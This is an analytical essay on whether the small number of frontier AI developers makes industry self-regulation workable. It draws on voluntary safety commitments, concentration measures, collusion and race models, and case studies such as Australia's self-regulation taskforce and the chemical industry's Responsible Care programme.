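# Market concentration among frontier AI developers as a condition for self-regulation

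## The claim that a few large firms can regulate themselves

In industry self-regulation, firms collectively set and enforce rules on their own conduct without a legal duty to do so. It has a long history in industries where accidents kill people. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) credits industry consortia in aviation and nuclear power with a key part in making both safer. A common claim is that self-regulation works when a few large firms dominate an industry and struggles when many firms compete.

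The claim matters for AI because only a handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose models, and governments have so far left much of the rule-making to them. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that, with so few companies, lawmakers can see fairly easily what each is doing, and the companies' practices will probably become the benchmark for the developers behind them. Ball therefore supports private oversight authorised by government. The self-regulation claim goes further by leaving government out.

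### What self-regulation is and is not

Industry self-regulation is different from a safety policy that a single company writes for itself, though people often confuse the two. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, an example of a single-company policy, names levels of dangerous capability, such as significant help to a person with basic technical training in making a biological weapon. It also names the safeguards Anthropic must have in place once a model reaches those levels. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve such policies. Eight of them set out conditions under which the company would halt development of a model. These are serious promises on paper, but each company sets its own thresholds and can change them, and OpenAI could follow its policy exactly without changing anything Meta does.

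Some companies' policies also depend on what their rivals do, even when each company adopts its policy alone. OpenAI's policy has a competitor clause, which lets the company relax a safeguard if a rival releases a comparable model without one. This dependence is the reason to care about collective restraint, an agreement or shared practice by which rival developers each refrain from something they would otherwise do, such as training or releasing a model.

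Government regulation differs from self-regulation because the law imposes the duty. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, requires every large frontier developer to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The company still decides most of what goes into the framework, but the state can fine it for breaking the law.

Some arrangements fall between self-regulation and government regulation. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for US brokers, is a private body, but federal law requires most brokerage firms to join it or a similar body, and a federal agency supervises it. Under Ball's proposal, the government would license private certifiers, and developers that opted in would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Neither arrangement is strictly self-regulation, because both depend on state power.

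A less comfortable comparison is with a price cartel, which is also an agreement among rivals to hold back. Each member of a cartel likewise does best if the others comply while it secretly does not. Cartel members restrict supply to raise prices for their own benefit, whereas firms that regulate themselves restrict their conduct with the stated aim of sparing other people harm. In AI the two can overlap, because a pact to delay a dangerous model also keeps a product off the market. Ball notes that even sharing safety information directly between developers could violate antitrust law, which prohibits competitors from colluding.

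### The developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the best-known example. The other main American developers are Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI, which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon also train their own models, but they matter at least as much as investors in OpenAI and Anthropic and as suppliers of their computing power. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips these companies use, also publishes models and signs many of the same pledges.

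The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. They have released many of their best systems as open-weight models, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run or modify them.

A fast follower is a developer that matches the leaders' capabilities within months. DeepSeek was one in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek reported scores comparable to those of OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had previewed about four months earlier. The time between a leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it is the lag, in this case about four months. A fast follower with a short enough lag is itself a frontier developer by the definition above, but an agreement among "the frontier developers" might not include it.

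### What developers have agreed so far

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made the first joint pledge, a set of promises to the Biden administration on safety and security. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* records these promises. Inflection was then a start-up that aimed to build frontier models. Within a year, Microsoft had hired away its founders and most of its staff.

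That same month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023) lists safety research, independent evaluations and shared best practices among the Forum's aims. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum has since made grants for safety research, and in March 2025 it announced an agreement among members to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

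According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a firm that wants to join must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, and must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety and society. It must also have a review process that may lead it to delay or suspend a release, and must help fund the Forum for at least three years. None of these criteria sets a common point at which every member must stop. Members share information and fund research together, but each decides alone what to release.

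The second arrangement is broader and more demanding. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which sixteen companies had signed. The signatories promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models. According to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*, they also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate the risks. Each company decides what level of risk is too high. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the signatories by region. Besides the American giants, they included Cohere and Mistral AI, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the Gulf, and Naver, Samsung and Zhipu from Asia. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original sixteen.

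Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. In December 2025, METR found twelve published policies, none of them from Zhipu. A company that signs and then publishes nothing faces no penalty.

Developers and governments added to these arrangements in 2026, after a series of security incidents involving AI agents and public calls by some developers for pacing, which means deliberately slowing improvement in the most capable models without stopping development. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. They promised internal controls, outside audits and a review by an independent board committee. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that nobody announced a way to enforce these promises and that President Trump called the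 deal "morally binding".

In December, the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledges are still voluntary, and LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, found no known consequence for a company that misses a deadline.

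OpenAI has confirmed that it is working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulator modelled on FINRA. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The three companies hope to launch the body by early 2027 under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its rules would cover how developers test models before release, how they report safety incidents, and which outside auditors count as qualified. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that its enforcement powers remain undefined. The companies first wanted federal oversight but gave up on it when a draft executive order stalled. The new body would have a private rulebook like FINRA's, but it would lack the legal duty to join that gives FINRA its power over brokers.

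As self-regulation, all of these arrangements are stronger on setting rules than on enforcing them. Governments convened several of them, which makes those slightly less clear examples of self-regulation, but no signatory took on a legal duty by signing.

### Outsiders and free riders

An outsider is a firm in the same industry that has not joined an agreement and is free to act against it. Meta could begin as an outsider to the planned standards authority. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of the plan, that the first round of evaluations will probably not cover Meta or many developers of open-weight models, though the standards could apply to them later if they develop a capable enough model. The account also describes a worry within the industry that the authority could become a barrier to entry, with competitors shut out of writing the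 standards. That would make it somewhat more like a cartel.

A free rider is a firm that benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. Suppose Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each hold back a new model for three months of extra testing, and this prevents an accident that would have turned the public against the whole industry. If xAI skipped the testing, it would still benefit from the public's goodwill, and it would have three months to win customers with a newer product.

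Outsiders and free riders are often the same firms, but not always. A company can sign an agreement and free ride by cheating on it, and an outsider may test its models as carefully as any member does.

### Measuring how few is few

The simpler of economists' two standard measures of market concentration adds up the market shares of the largest firms, usually the top four. If those four make 90 percent of all sales, the four-firm concentration ratio is 90 percent. The ratio is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how the top four divide their share of the market.

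The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) takes that into account. Take each firm's percentage share of the market, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first firm's share, s₂ the second's, and so on for all n firms. The sum is highest, at 100² = 10,000, when one firm has the whole market, and it is near 0 when the market consists of many tiny firms. If n firms are the same size, each has a share of 100/n, so the sum is n × (100/n)², or 10,000/n. Four equal firms therefore give 2,500 and ten give 1,000.

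The HHI gives large firms extra weight because it squares each firm's market share. If one market has four firms with 25 percent each and another has four firms with 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent, the four-firm ratio is 100 percent in both. The HHI is 2,500 in the first market and 4,900 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 5,200 in the second. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index. This number is about 1.9 for the second market, so it is roughly as concentrated as a market split equally between two firms. The merger guidelines that US antitrust agencies issued in 2023 class a market as highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800, a threshold equivalent to between five and six equal-sized firms.

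Both measures depend on the choice of what to count (revenue, users, computing power) and which firms to include in the market. They also weigh a firm only by its share, so a developer with 1 percent of sales adds one point to the HHI, however capable its models are.

### The argument, premise by premise

With these terms in place, the case for self-regulation at the frontier comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

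1. The fewer the firms in an industry, the easier it is for them to reach collective restraint and to keep it.
2. A few firms make frontier AI.
3. That will remain true for long enough for the restraint to do its work.
4. Those few firms include everyone whose refusal would undo the restraint.

Therefore, frontier developers can restrain themselves.

Each premise can be false even if the other three are true. The first is a general claim about industries, and it would be false if three rivals who watch each other closely were no better at keeping a promise than thirty. The second depends on measurement, and the answer may change with how the market is defined. The third is a forecast. Four companies might dominate today but face twenty capable competitors in two years if training became cheap enough.

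Although the second and fourth premises are both about who the firms are, the second concerns their market shares and the fourth concerns who has the power to undermine the agreement. Even a highly concentrated market can contain a small developer that is able and willing to release a model the large firms have agreed to hold back. Whether such a developer can undermine the agreement depends on what the agreement is for. Members who only want to exchange warnings about security flaws lose little when a rival stays out. But if they want to prevent a dangerous capability from becoming available for a year, one outside developer able to build it may be enough to defeat that aim.

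The conclusion that a few firms can regulate themselves also does not follow from the first premise, that self-restraint is easier for a few firms than for many. Restraint might be easier for four firms than for forty and still be too hard for four, so anyone who relies on the argument has to show that the advantage of small numbers is large enough for the kind of restraint they have in mind.

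## Why fewer firms should make restraint easier

At least five mechanisms could make restraint easier for a few firms than for many. Each works only under certain conditions, so having only a handful of firms can still do little to help an industry restrain itself. Some mechanisms also conflict, because a very large firm makes some kinds of cooperation easier and others harder.

### A large firm's share of the benefit

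The oldest argument comes from *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965). It concerns collective goods, which benefit every member of a group whether or not that member helped pay for them. Each member wants the good but would rather the others bought it. One member will still buy it alone if its own share of the benefit exceeds the full cost. This happens when F > C/V, where C is the cost of the good, V is its value to the whole group, and F is the fraction of that value the member receives.

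Suppose a shared laboratory for testing dangerous capabilities would cost $300 million and save AI developers $1 billion in accidents and lost trust. A developer that received 40 percent of the benefit would gain $400 million, so it would build the laboratory even if nobody else contributed. If ten developers shared the benefit equally, each would gain only $100 million, and none would build it alone.

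Olson expects even a small group to provide too little of the collective good. The largest member stops spending once another dollar would bring it less than a dollar of benefit, and the smaller members, who already benefit from its spending, often add nothing. Olson calls this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. A group with one dominant member is therefore more likely to get the good than a group of the same size whose members are equal.

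The argument is much weaker when one firm's gain is another's loss. Olson separates inclusive collective goods, which newcomers can enjoy while taking little or nothing from the others, from exclusive ones, where the others lose whatever a newcomer takes. Shared research on software vulnerabilities is inclusive, while a high price that firms maintain by restricting output is exclusive, because an outsider can expand and take the customers those firms turned away. Providing an exclusive good usually requires every firm to take part, so any single firm can hold out for most of the gain. Olson allows an exception where the outsider's costs rise steeply as it grows, as they might for a developer short of computing power.

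Holding back a model is closer to the exclusive case, since customers who wanted it can go to a rival. A laboratory costs the same whoever pays for it, but the cost of delaying a product rises with market share. A firm with 40 percent of the market gets more of the benefit than a firm with 5 percent, but it also gives up far more by delaying.

In *Collective action*, a review of Olson's book after fifty years, Sandler (2015) argues that the validity of the book's claims depends on several conditions. One is how individual contributions combine into a total. Money for research adds up, so one firm that gives a lot can make up for three that give little, but no amount of restraint by Google can cancel out another developer's release.

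### Repeated dealing

Firms that deal with each other repeatedly can punish one another for breaking a promise. Whether this threat deters them depends on how much they value future profit. Economists express this as a discount factor, δ, the value today of one dollar of profit a period from now. If a period is a year, a firm with δ = 0.9 treats a dollar of next year's profit as worth 90 cents today.

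Suppose n equal firms have an agreement that is worth π to them jointly in each period, so that each receives π/n. A firm that cheats takes the whole of π once. The others then stop cooperating for good, and nobody gains anything more. A firm that keeps the agreement receives

π/n + δπ/n + δ²π/n + … = π / [n(1 − δ)]

and one that cheats receives π. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if π / [n(1 − δ)] ≥ π, which simplifies to

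δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, derives this condition for firms that keep prices high. Having more firms makes the agreement harder to sustain because each has a smaller stake in it and can take more from the others by breaking it. If the discount factor reflects only an interest rate, the condition also gives the highest rate per period at which the agreement can survive.

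| Equal firms | Lowest discount factor | Highest interest rate per period |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 11% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 5% |

These thresholds look easy for four firms to meet partly because the base case assumes that no new firm enters the market and that firms notice cheating at once. Ivaldi and colleagues relax both assumptions for two firms, and the same algebra extends to any number. If an entrant appears with probability q in each future period and eliminates that period's gain, the threshold becomes (n − 1)/(n − q). With an even chance of entry in each period, four firms need a discount factor of 0.86, the same as seven firms need when entry is impossible.

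The speed of detection can matter more than the number of firms. If a firm can gain from cheating for T periods before the others respond, the threshold rises to (1 − 1/n)^(1/T). For four firms that take four periods to respond, the threshold is 0.93, compared with 0.90 for ten firms that respond immediately.

Unequal size makes this kind of agreement harder to keep, although it helps in Olson's account. The smallest firm has the least to lose from a breakdown and the most to gain by taking the other firms' customers, so the threshold is 1 minus its market share. For four equal firms the threshold is 0.75, and for firms with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent it is 0.90. The agreement would therefore be harder to keep in the second market, even though its HHI is about twice as high. Ivaldi and colleagues caution that market shares are partly a symptom of differences in costs or product quality,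 which are usually the real obstacle.

Growth, by contrast, makes restraint easier. When a market grows by 20 percent each period, tomorrow's profits are larger than today's, and the threshold for four equal firms falls from 0.75 to 0.625. This holds only if the number of firms stays fixed, but fast-growing markets tend to attract entrants.

A discount factor above the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't make it likely. The same firms could just as rationally keep competing, and Ivaldi and colleagues note that theory doesn't predict which will happen.

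### Bargaining and catching cheats

If every pair of firms has something to settle, an agreement should be easier to reach among fewer firms, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of firms. A group of n firms has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which gives 6 pairs for four firms, 45 for ten and 190 for twenty.

The argument that smaller groups coordinate more easily is probably the most intuitive one, but its support is weaker than its popularity suggests. Ivaldi and colleagues found little economic literature on whether larger groups have more trouble coordinating. An industry body can also reduce the number of separate negotiations by drafting one text for everyone. Similarity between firms may matter as much as their number. For example, a developer that gives away its model weights and one that sells subscriptions could find it harder to agree on a release rule than ten subscription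 businesses would.

*A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) shifted attention from how firms reach agreements to how they police them. A firm that can cheat in secret earns more by cheating, so an agreement lasts only if the other firms can detect it. In Stigler's model, firms agree on prices and detect secret discounts by watching where customers go. Because some customers change sellers by chance, a careful cheater can hide a modest gain among them.

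Stigler calculated how much business a cheating firm could take from one rival before that rival became suspicious. In a market of 100 buyers who return to their usual seller 95 percent of the time, it could take about 4 percent of a firm's average sales, whether the market has four sellers or ten. But it can take this amount from every rival at once, so the temptation to cheat grows roughly in proportion to the number of rivals. The undetected gain is about 13 percent of average sales with three rivals and about 38 percent with nine.

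Carlton and Peltzman (2010) call the theory a central pillar of merger policy in most of the world. Competition authorities use it to identify markets where firms could collude against their customers, so the conditions that favour self-regulation also worry those authorities.

The kind of promise matters as well as the number of firms. Stigler points out that if each secret discount has a 1 percent chance of being discovered by a rival, a seller who gives 100 of them has a 63 percent chance of exposure, and one who gives 1,000 is almost certain to be caught. A developer that breaks a promise by releasing a model to millions of people is like the seller who gives 1,000 discounts. But breaking a promise not to train a model need not involve any customers, so rivals can't infer anything from their own sales. Four firms could police a promise about releases by reading the news. To police a promise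 about training, they would need something like inspections, and Stigler thought that even access to a firm's accounts gave only limited assurance.

### Shared reputation

An accident at one company can damage every company in the industry if the public, investors or lawmakers don't distinguish between them. Suppose a serious accident at one developer leads to restrictions that cost the industry $10 billion, split equally among its firms. Each firm would lose $2.5 billion in an industry of four, but $500 million in an industry of twenty. Each of the four firms would therefore have five times as much reason to spend money on preventing such accidents, and to press a careless rival to do the same.

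This is Olson's argument applied to avoiding a loss, but here a firm also suffers from its rivals' mistakes. The argument fails when people can tell the firms apart. If customers blame only the company that had the accident, its competitors may gain as customers switch to them.

Having fewer firms gives each one a larger stake in the industry's reputation, but it also makes it easier to remember which firm did what. Someone who can't name any chemical plant operator may well know which company makes ChatGPT. Shared reputation is therefore likely to encourage restraint most strongly where the penalty falls on every firm regardless of fault, for example when a legislature responds to one company's accident by restricting the whole technology.

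### Market power and the cost of restraint

Restraint costs money, and a firm in a highly competitive market may be unable to raise its price to pay for it. *Self-Regulation of Pollution* (Garvie 1997) models this with a small number of identical firms that choose how much to produce and how much to spend on cutting emissions. In the model, consumers buy less when they know that emissions are high. When a firm installs cleaner equipment, demand and price both rise.

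A firm with market power takes into account that cleaning up raises the price it can charge. In a perfectly competitive market, each firm is too small to affect the price, so this incentive disappears. Firms can also free-ride, because one firm's cleaner equipment raises demand for the others. Garvie compares codes that each company adopts alone with a code that an industry association sets for everyone, and finds that the industry code leads to more pollution control and more output. Voluntary codes come closest to the ideal in highly concentrated industries and for pollutants that accumulate. The losses from relying on them are smaller for more toxic pollutants.

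The result depends on consumers knowing about the harm and caring enough to change what they buy. A bank choosing an AI model may well pay extra for one that doesn't leak its clients' data. It has much less reason to pay for safeguards against a stranger using the same model to design a pathogen, since the victims would mostly be other people. Market power would then give the developer the money for safeguards but no commercial reason to add them.

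### How many firms can still cooperate?

These arguments all imply that fewer firms are better, but they don't establish how many count as few. *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition, Where 4 Are Few and 6 Are Many* (Selten, 1973) gives an exact answer for one imaginary market, using a mathematical model rather than an experiment. Each firm first decides whether to join negotiations over a cartel. Those that join can then set binding limits on their output, and finally every firm chooses how much to sell. Because no firm can break an agreement, the only danger to the cartel comes from firms that prefer to stay outside it.

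In Selten's units, all the firms together can earn at most 1/4, so an equal share among n firms is 1/(4n). If one firm stays out while the others restrict their combined output to the most profitable level, the outsider earns 1/16. With four firms, an equal share is also 1/16, so no firm gains by staying out. With five, the share falls to 1/20 and staying out is more profitable. The probability that a working cartel forms is 100 percent for two, three or four firms, about 22 percent for five and about 1 percent for six. Selten expected the dividing line to move with different costs and demand, but usually to remain fairly sharp.

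In laboratory tests, people have trouble cooperating in even smaller groups. Researchers typically have each participant play a firm and choose an output every round, with the price falling as total output rises. They compare the result with the output that maximises joint profit and with the Cournot-Nash equilibrium, at which no firm can do better by changing its own output alone. In a market like Selten's, joint profit is highest when the firms together sell 50 percent of the quantity that would push the price down to cost. In equilibrium, two firms together sell 67 percent of that quantity and four sell 80 percent, so four firms have to cut total output further to maximise joint profit.

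Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, ran such markets with two to five firms. Two-firm markets restricted output more than four-firm markets, and more of the two-firm markets counted as collusive. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, a 2021 paper, reviews several later experiments with similar results. In one, output became more collusive as the number of firms fell from six to four, and again from four to two.

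Four firms may not learn to collude even when given a long time to do so. An earlier experiment had found that markets that were very competitive for the first 25 to 50 rounds slowly became collusive over 1,200. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated the experiment and got the same result with two firms. With four firms, no market became permanently collusive, even after more than a thousand rounds. Average output stayed above the Cournot-Nash level throughout, which means these groups competed harder than standard theory predicts.

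This weakens a claim about "a handful" of firms, though the number four may not apply directly to AI. Several of the comparisons in the 2021 review come from versions of the experiment in which participants couldn't communicate. Executives at rival AI companies can talk to each other, within the limits of antitrust law, and can hire auditors. They also have far more money at stake than laboratory participants.

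Experiments on collective goods are more encouraging. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2018) tested groups of up to 100 people and found that large groups could provide a shared benefit much as small ones did, even when one person's contribution made almost no difference. Olson's distinction may explain why the two kinds of experiment had different results. A participant who gives nothing to a common fund benefits from the others' contributions but doesn't take their money. In a market experiment, a participant who expands output lowers the price for everyone and profits from the others' restraint. If so, developers may find it quite easy to fund safety research together but much harder to delay products together, however many of them there are.

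### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which the teams have no agreement and all want to be first. Each of n teams has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

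A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 1, a team with no capability that takes no precautions can match the most capable team taking every precaution. If μ is 5, cutting corners makes much less difference.

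The model is easiest to solve when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to a rival with the same safety level. The cost is the extra danger in the cases where the team wins anyway, which comes to ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

s = μ/(e × n),

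or complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. With μ and e both equal to 1, the probability of disaster is 50 percent for two teams, 75 percent for four and 90 percent for ten. Additional teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to be the winner, and so bears less of the risk that it creates by skimping.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's capability. The table shows values calculated from their formulas at an enmity of 0.5.

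| What teams know | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 5 | 5 teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two in most of these cases, and much more dangerous when skimping is an effective way to win. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams become safer than two once μ passes about 3.8. By then the risk has fallen to about 5 percent for both, so the exception does little to weaken the case for fewer teams where the danger is greatest.

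Information about rivals can support restraint or undermine it, depending on whether it concerns their compliance or their capabilities. In Stigler's account, information sustains an agreement by letting firms detect cheating. In the race model, teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, because a leader who can see a close rival cuts precautions to stay ahead. Developers could in principle let an auditor check their precautions without showing each other how capable their next model is, though the same inspection might easily reveal both.

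The case in which all teams know each other's capabilities also shows why the number of developers can be misleading. In that case, the leader's safety depends only on enmity and on its lead over the second-place team. A sixth team can therefore change the leader's safety a great deal if it enters just behind the leader, but has no effect if it enters far behind.

The model leaves out several things that matter for frontier AI. Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could differ between pairs of teams, that teams could be unsure how capable they are, and that the race could unfold over time. The teams in the model also make no agreements. The results suggest that collective restraint would have less to prevent with fewer teams, but they don't show whether the teams could keep a promise to each other.

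### When winning ends the game

The argument from repeated dealing assumes that a firm that cheats will have to deal with its rivals again. That may not be true in a race for a decisive prize. If the first company to build a sufficiently powerful AI gains a lead that nobody can reverse, its rivals can no longer punish it by ending their cooperation. Two firms might then fail to restrain themselves just as twenty would.

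The advantage of having few firms shrinks quickly as the prize for cheating grows. If cheating brings a prize worth k periods of the whole industry's gain from cooperation, instead of one period's, the threshold in the earlier condition becomes 1 − 1/(nk). With a prize worth ten periods, two firms need a discount factor of 0.95, the same as twenty firms need when the prize is worth one period. With a prize worth a hundred periods, two firms need 0.995. Ivaldi and colleagues make a similar point about markets with drastic innovation, where a breakthrough reduces both the value of future cooperation and rivals' ability to retaliate.

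One reply is that even a one-shot race need not be reckless, because a disaster hurts the winner too. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams race only once, yet if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose complete safety whenever μ is at least e × n, the level of enmity times the number of teams. Having fewer teams therefore helps even without any threat of punishment. At an enmity of 0.5, two teams are completely safe once μ reaches 1, while ten need it to reach 5. But this is the most favourable case. When teams know who is ahead, some risk remains even with only two teams and a high μ. The reply also assumes that developers believe the danger is real, and a company that thinks its rivals exaggerate the risk has little reason to slow down.

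Developers could also make losing less painful by giving every company a claim on the winner's profits, or by joining a common project before the race ends. Either would reduce enmity and the reward for cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues recommend measures of this kind, including shared technology and mergers. Such an arrangement doesn't need a threat of later punishment, but it would have to bind the companies in advance to ensure that the winner pays. That is hard to do without courts or a government, so it goes beyond self-regulation in the strict sense.

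Another reply is that the race has many steps, because developers release models every few months. If a company abandons a safeguard in March, its competitors may have abandoned theirs by June. The first company gains only a short head start if the others can respond before anyone wins. But the same ability to respond can produce a gradual race to the bottom. Armstrong and colleagues describe teams that each reduce their precautions a little, then a little more as the others follow. Watching each other closely supports restraint only if the companies have first agreed on what restraint requires.

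A known end to a series of encounters can undermine deterrence. Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, considers a chain store that faces possible competitors in one town after another. Fighting the last competitor can't deter anyone else, so the store has no reason to do it. Since everyone can foresee this, the store has no reason to fight in the second-to-last town either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Selten doubted that real people would behave this way and thought that explaining their behavior required a theory of limited rationality.

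AI developers are in a somewhat better position than the chain store because none of them knows which model, if any, will be the decisive one. Suppose the race has a 10 percent chance of ending in any year, whatever the companies do, and that they discount money at 10 percent a year. Their effective discount factor is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, which is enough to sustain restraint among five equal firms in the basic model but not among six. But this calculation doesn't hold if cheating makes the end more likely, and a company would break a pact on training larger models because it hoped to build the decisive one first.

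The best reply may be that the prize isn't decisive. OpenAI's o1 had a lead of about four months over DeepSeek's R1, and a lead that short gives the leader little protection from retaliation. If followers continue to catch up that quickly, frontier AI is closer to a repeated game than to a race with one winner. But quick followers are also entrants, and in Ivaldi and colleagues' model, entry makes an agreement among the existing firms less valuable and harder to keep.

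## What studies of real industries found

Evidence from real industries supports the claim less clearly than the theory does. Much of this evidence comes from single industries or from the opinions of people who have worked in them, and some of those people concluded that having very few firms makes self-regulation worse.

### An inquiry that heard both answers

In 2000, an Australian government Taskforce on Industry Self-regulation asked what kinds of market self-regulation is most likely to work in. It took submissions from companies, regulators and consumer groups, and hired a consultancy, Tasman Asia Pacific, to study individual industries. The chapter on market structure is the Australian Treasury's *Industry environ. and market circumstances where self-reg is likely to be most effective*.

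The Australian Consumers' Association told the Taskforce that self-regulation works well in industries with a few large firms, such as banking or insurance, and contrasted these with financial planning, which has many small firms. Some industry associations agreed, because a smaller group could write detailed rules, while a larger one would settle for a generic code. The corporate regulator, ASIC, thought wide coverage was easier to achieve with fewer, larger firms because free riders were less of a problem.

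The consultant's report, Tasman Asia Pacific's *Analysis of market circumstances*, draws on case studies that include advertising, direct marketing, supermarkets, prescription drugs, accounting and general insurance. It reaches almost the opposite conclusion, that self-regulation tends to work better where relatively large numbers of competing firms sell similar products. Such firms can save money by running one scheme together, and because customers see their products as much the same, one firm's misconduct is likely to hurt the others' sales. Where economies of scale leave a very small number of firms in control of a market, Tasman expected them to use common rules to reduce competition among themselves.

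Tasman argued this point mainly from economic theory, and one of its cases fits it poorly. A few chains dominated Australian grocery retailing when supermarkets introduced bar-code scanners, and shoppers worried that they would be charged more than the shelf price. The supermarkets adopted a code that gave customers an item free if it scanned at the wrong price. Overcharging was already illegal, but nobody would go to court over a few cents, and Tasman judged that the code gave supermarkets a much better incentive to get prices right than the threat of legal action. Tasman also made an exception for drug companies, which have market power from their patents but still found it worthwhile to police each other's marketing, helped by staff scientists who could tell when a rival's claims were false.

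The Taskforce mostly agreed with its consultant. It thought self-regulation was most promising in a competitive market with similar products, because firms there might follow a code to stand out from rivals or for fear of losing customers. But it thought self-regulation was less effective among a broad spread of small businesses that don't communicate, and more effective in mature industries with an active association. These findings are compatible, since fifteen firms can compete hard and still know each other well. The Taskforce recommended judging each case separately instead of adopting a general rule, and thought that a well-designed scheme could sometimes overcome an unfavourable industry structure.

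The consumers' association and the consultant can both be right, because they judged self-regulation by different tests. The association worried about "cowboys" who refuse to take part, so it asked whether firms join a scheme and follow its rules. Tasman asked whether the rules leave consumers and the wider community better off. Three dominant firms could easily agree on a technical standard and follow it perfectly, which would pass the association's test, but they would fail Tasman's if the standard's main effect was to keep a fourth firm out. Firms can act together more easily when there are few of them, but what they do together depends on their interests.

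In the Taskforce's telecommunications example, carriers were developing codes on matters of commercial interest to them much faster than codes that protected consumers. The number of firms was the same in both cases, and only the aim of the codes differed.

The Taskforce's other main condition was that the problem should be clearly defined and carry a low risk of serious or widespread harm. This is largely a judgement about how much harm a failure would do. If a code on shelf prices fails, shoppers lose a little money, whereas a failed code on reactor safety could kill people. The condition therefore implies only that the public should be less willing to rely on self-regulation in dangerous industries, not that firms in those industries are worse at it.

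Tasman thought self-regulation would be least effective for highly complex products whose harmful effects neither suppliers nor consumers understand well. It also expected poor results where most of the harm falls on people who are neither customers nor competitors of the firms. Frontier AI fits both descriptions much better than groceries or insurance do, and a change in the number of developers would not alter that.

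### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Pollution is a hard test of self-regulation because most of the harm falls on outsiders. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, argues that profit-seeking firms will cut pollution voluntarily only if something makes them bear part of its cost. The most obvious pressure is the threat of regulation, but boycotts, protests and lawsuits can have the same effect. If the public can tell clean firms from dirty ones, each firm has a reason to improve by itself, so firms need a joint programme only when they share a reputation.

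In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the share prices of other chemical companies fell too. Between 1980 and 1990, the proportion of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry dropped from 30 to 14 percent. In 1989, the industry's main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care and required its members to take part.

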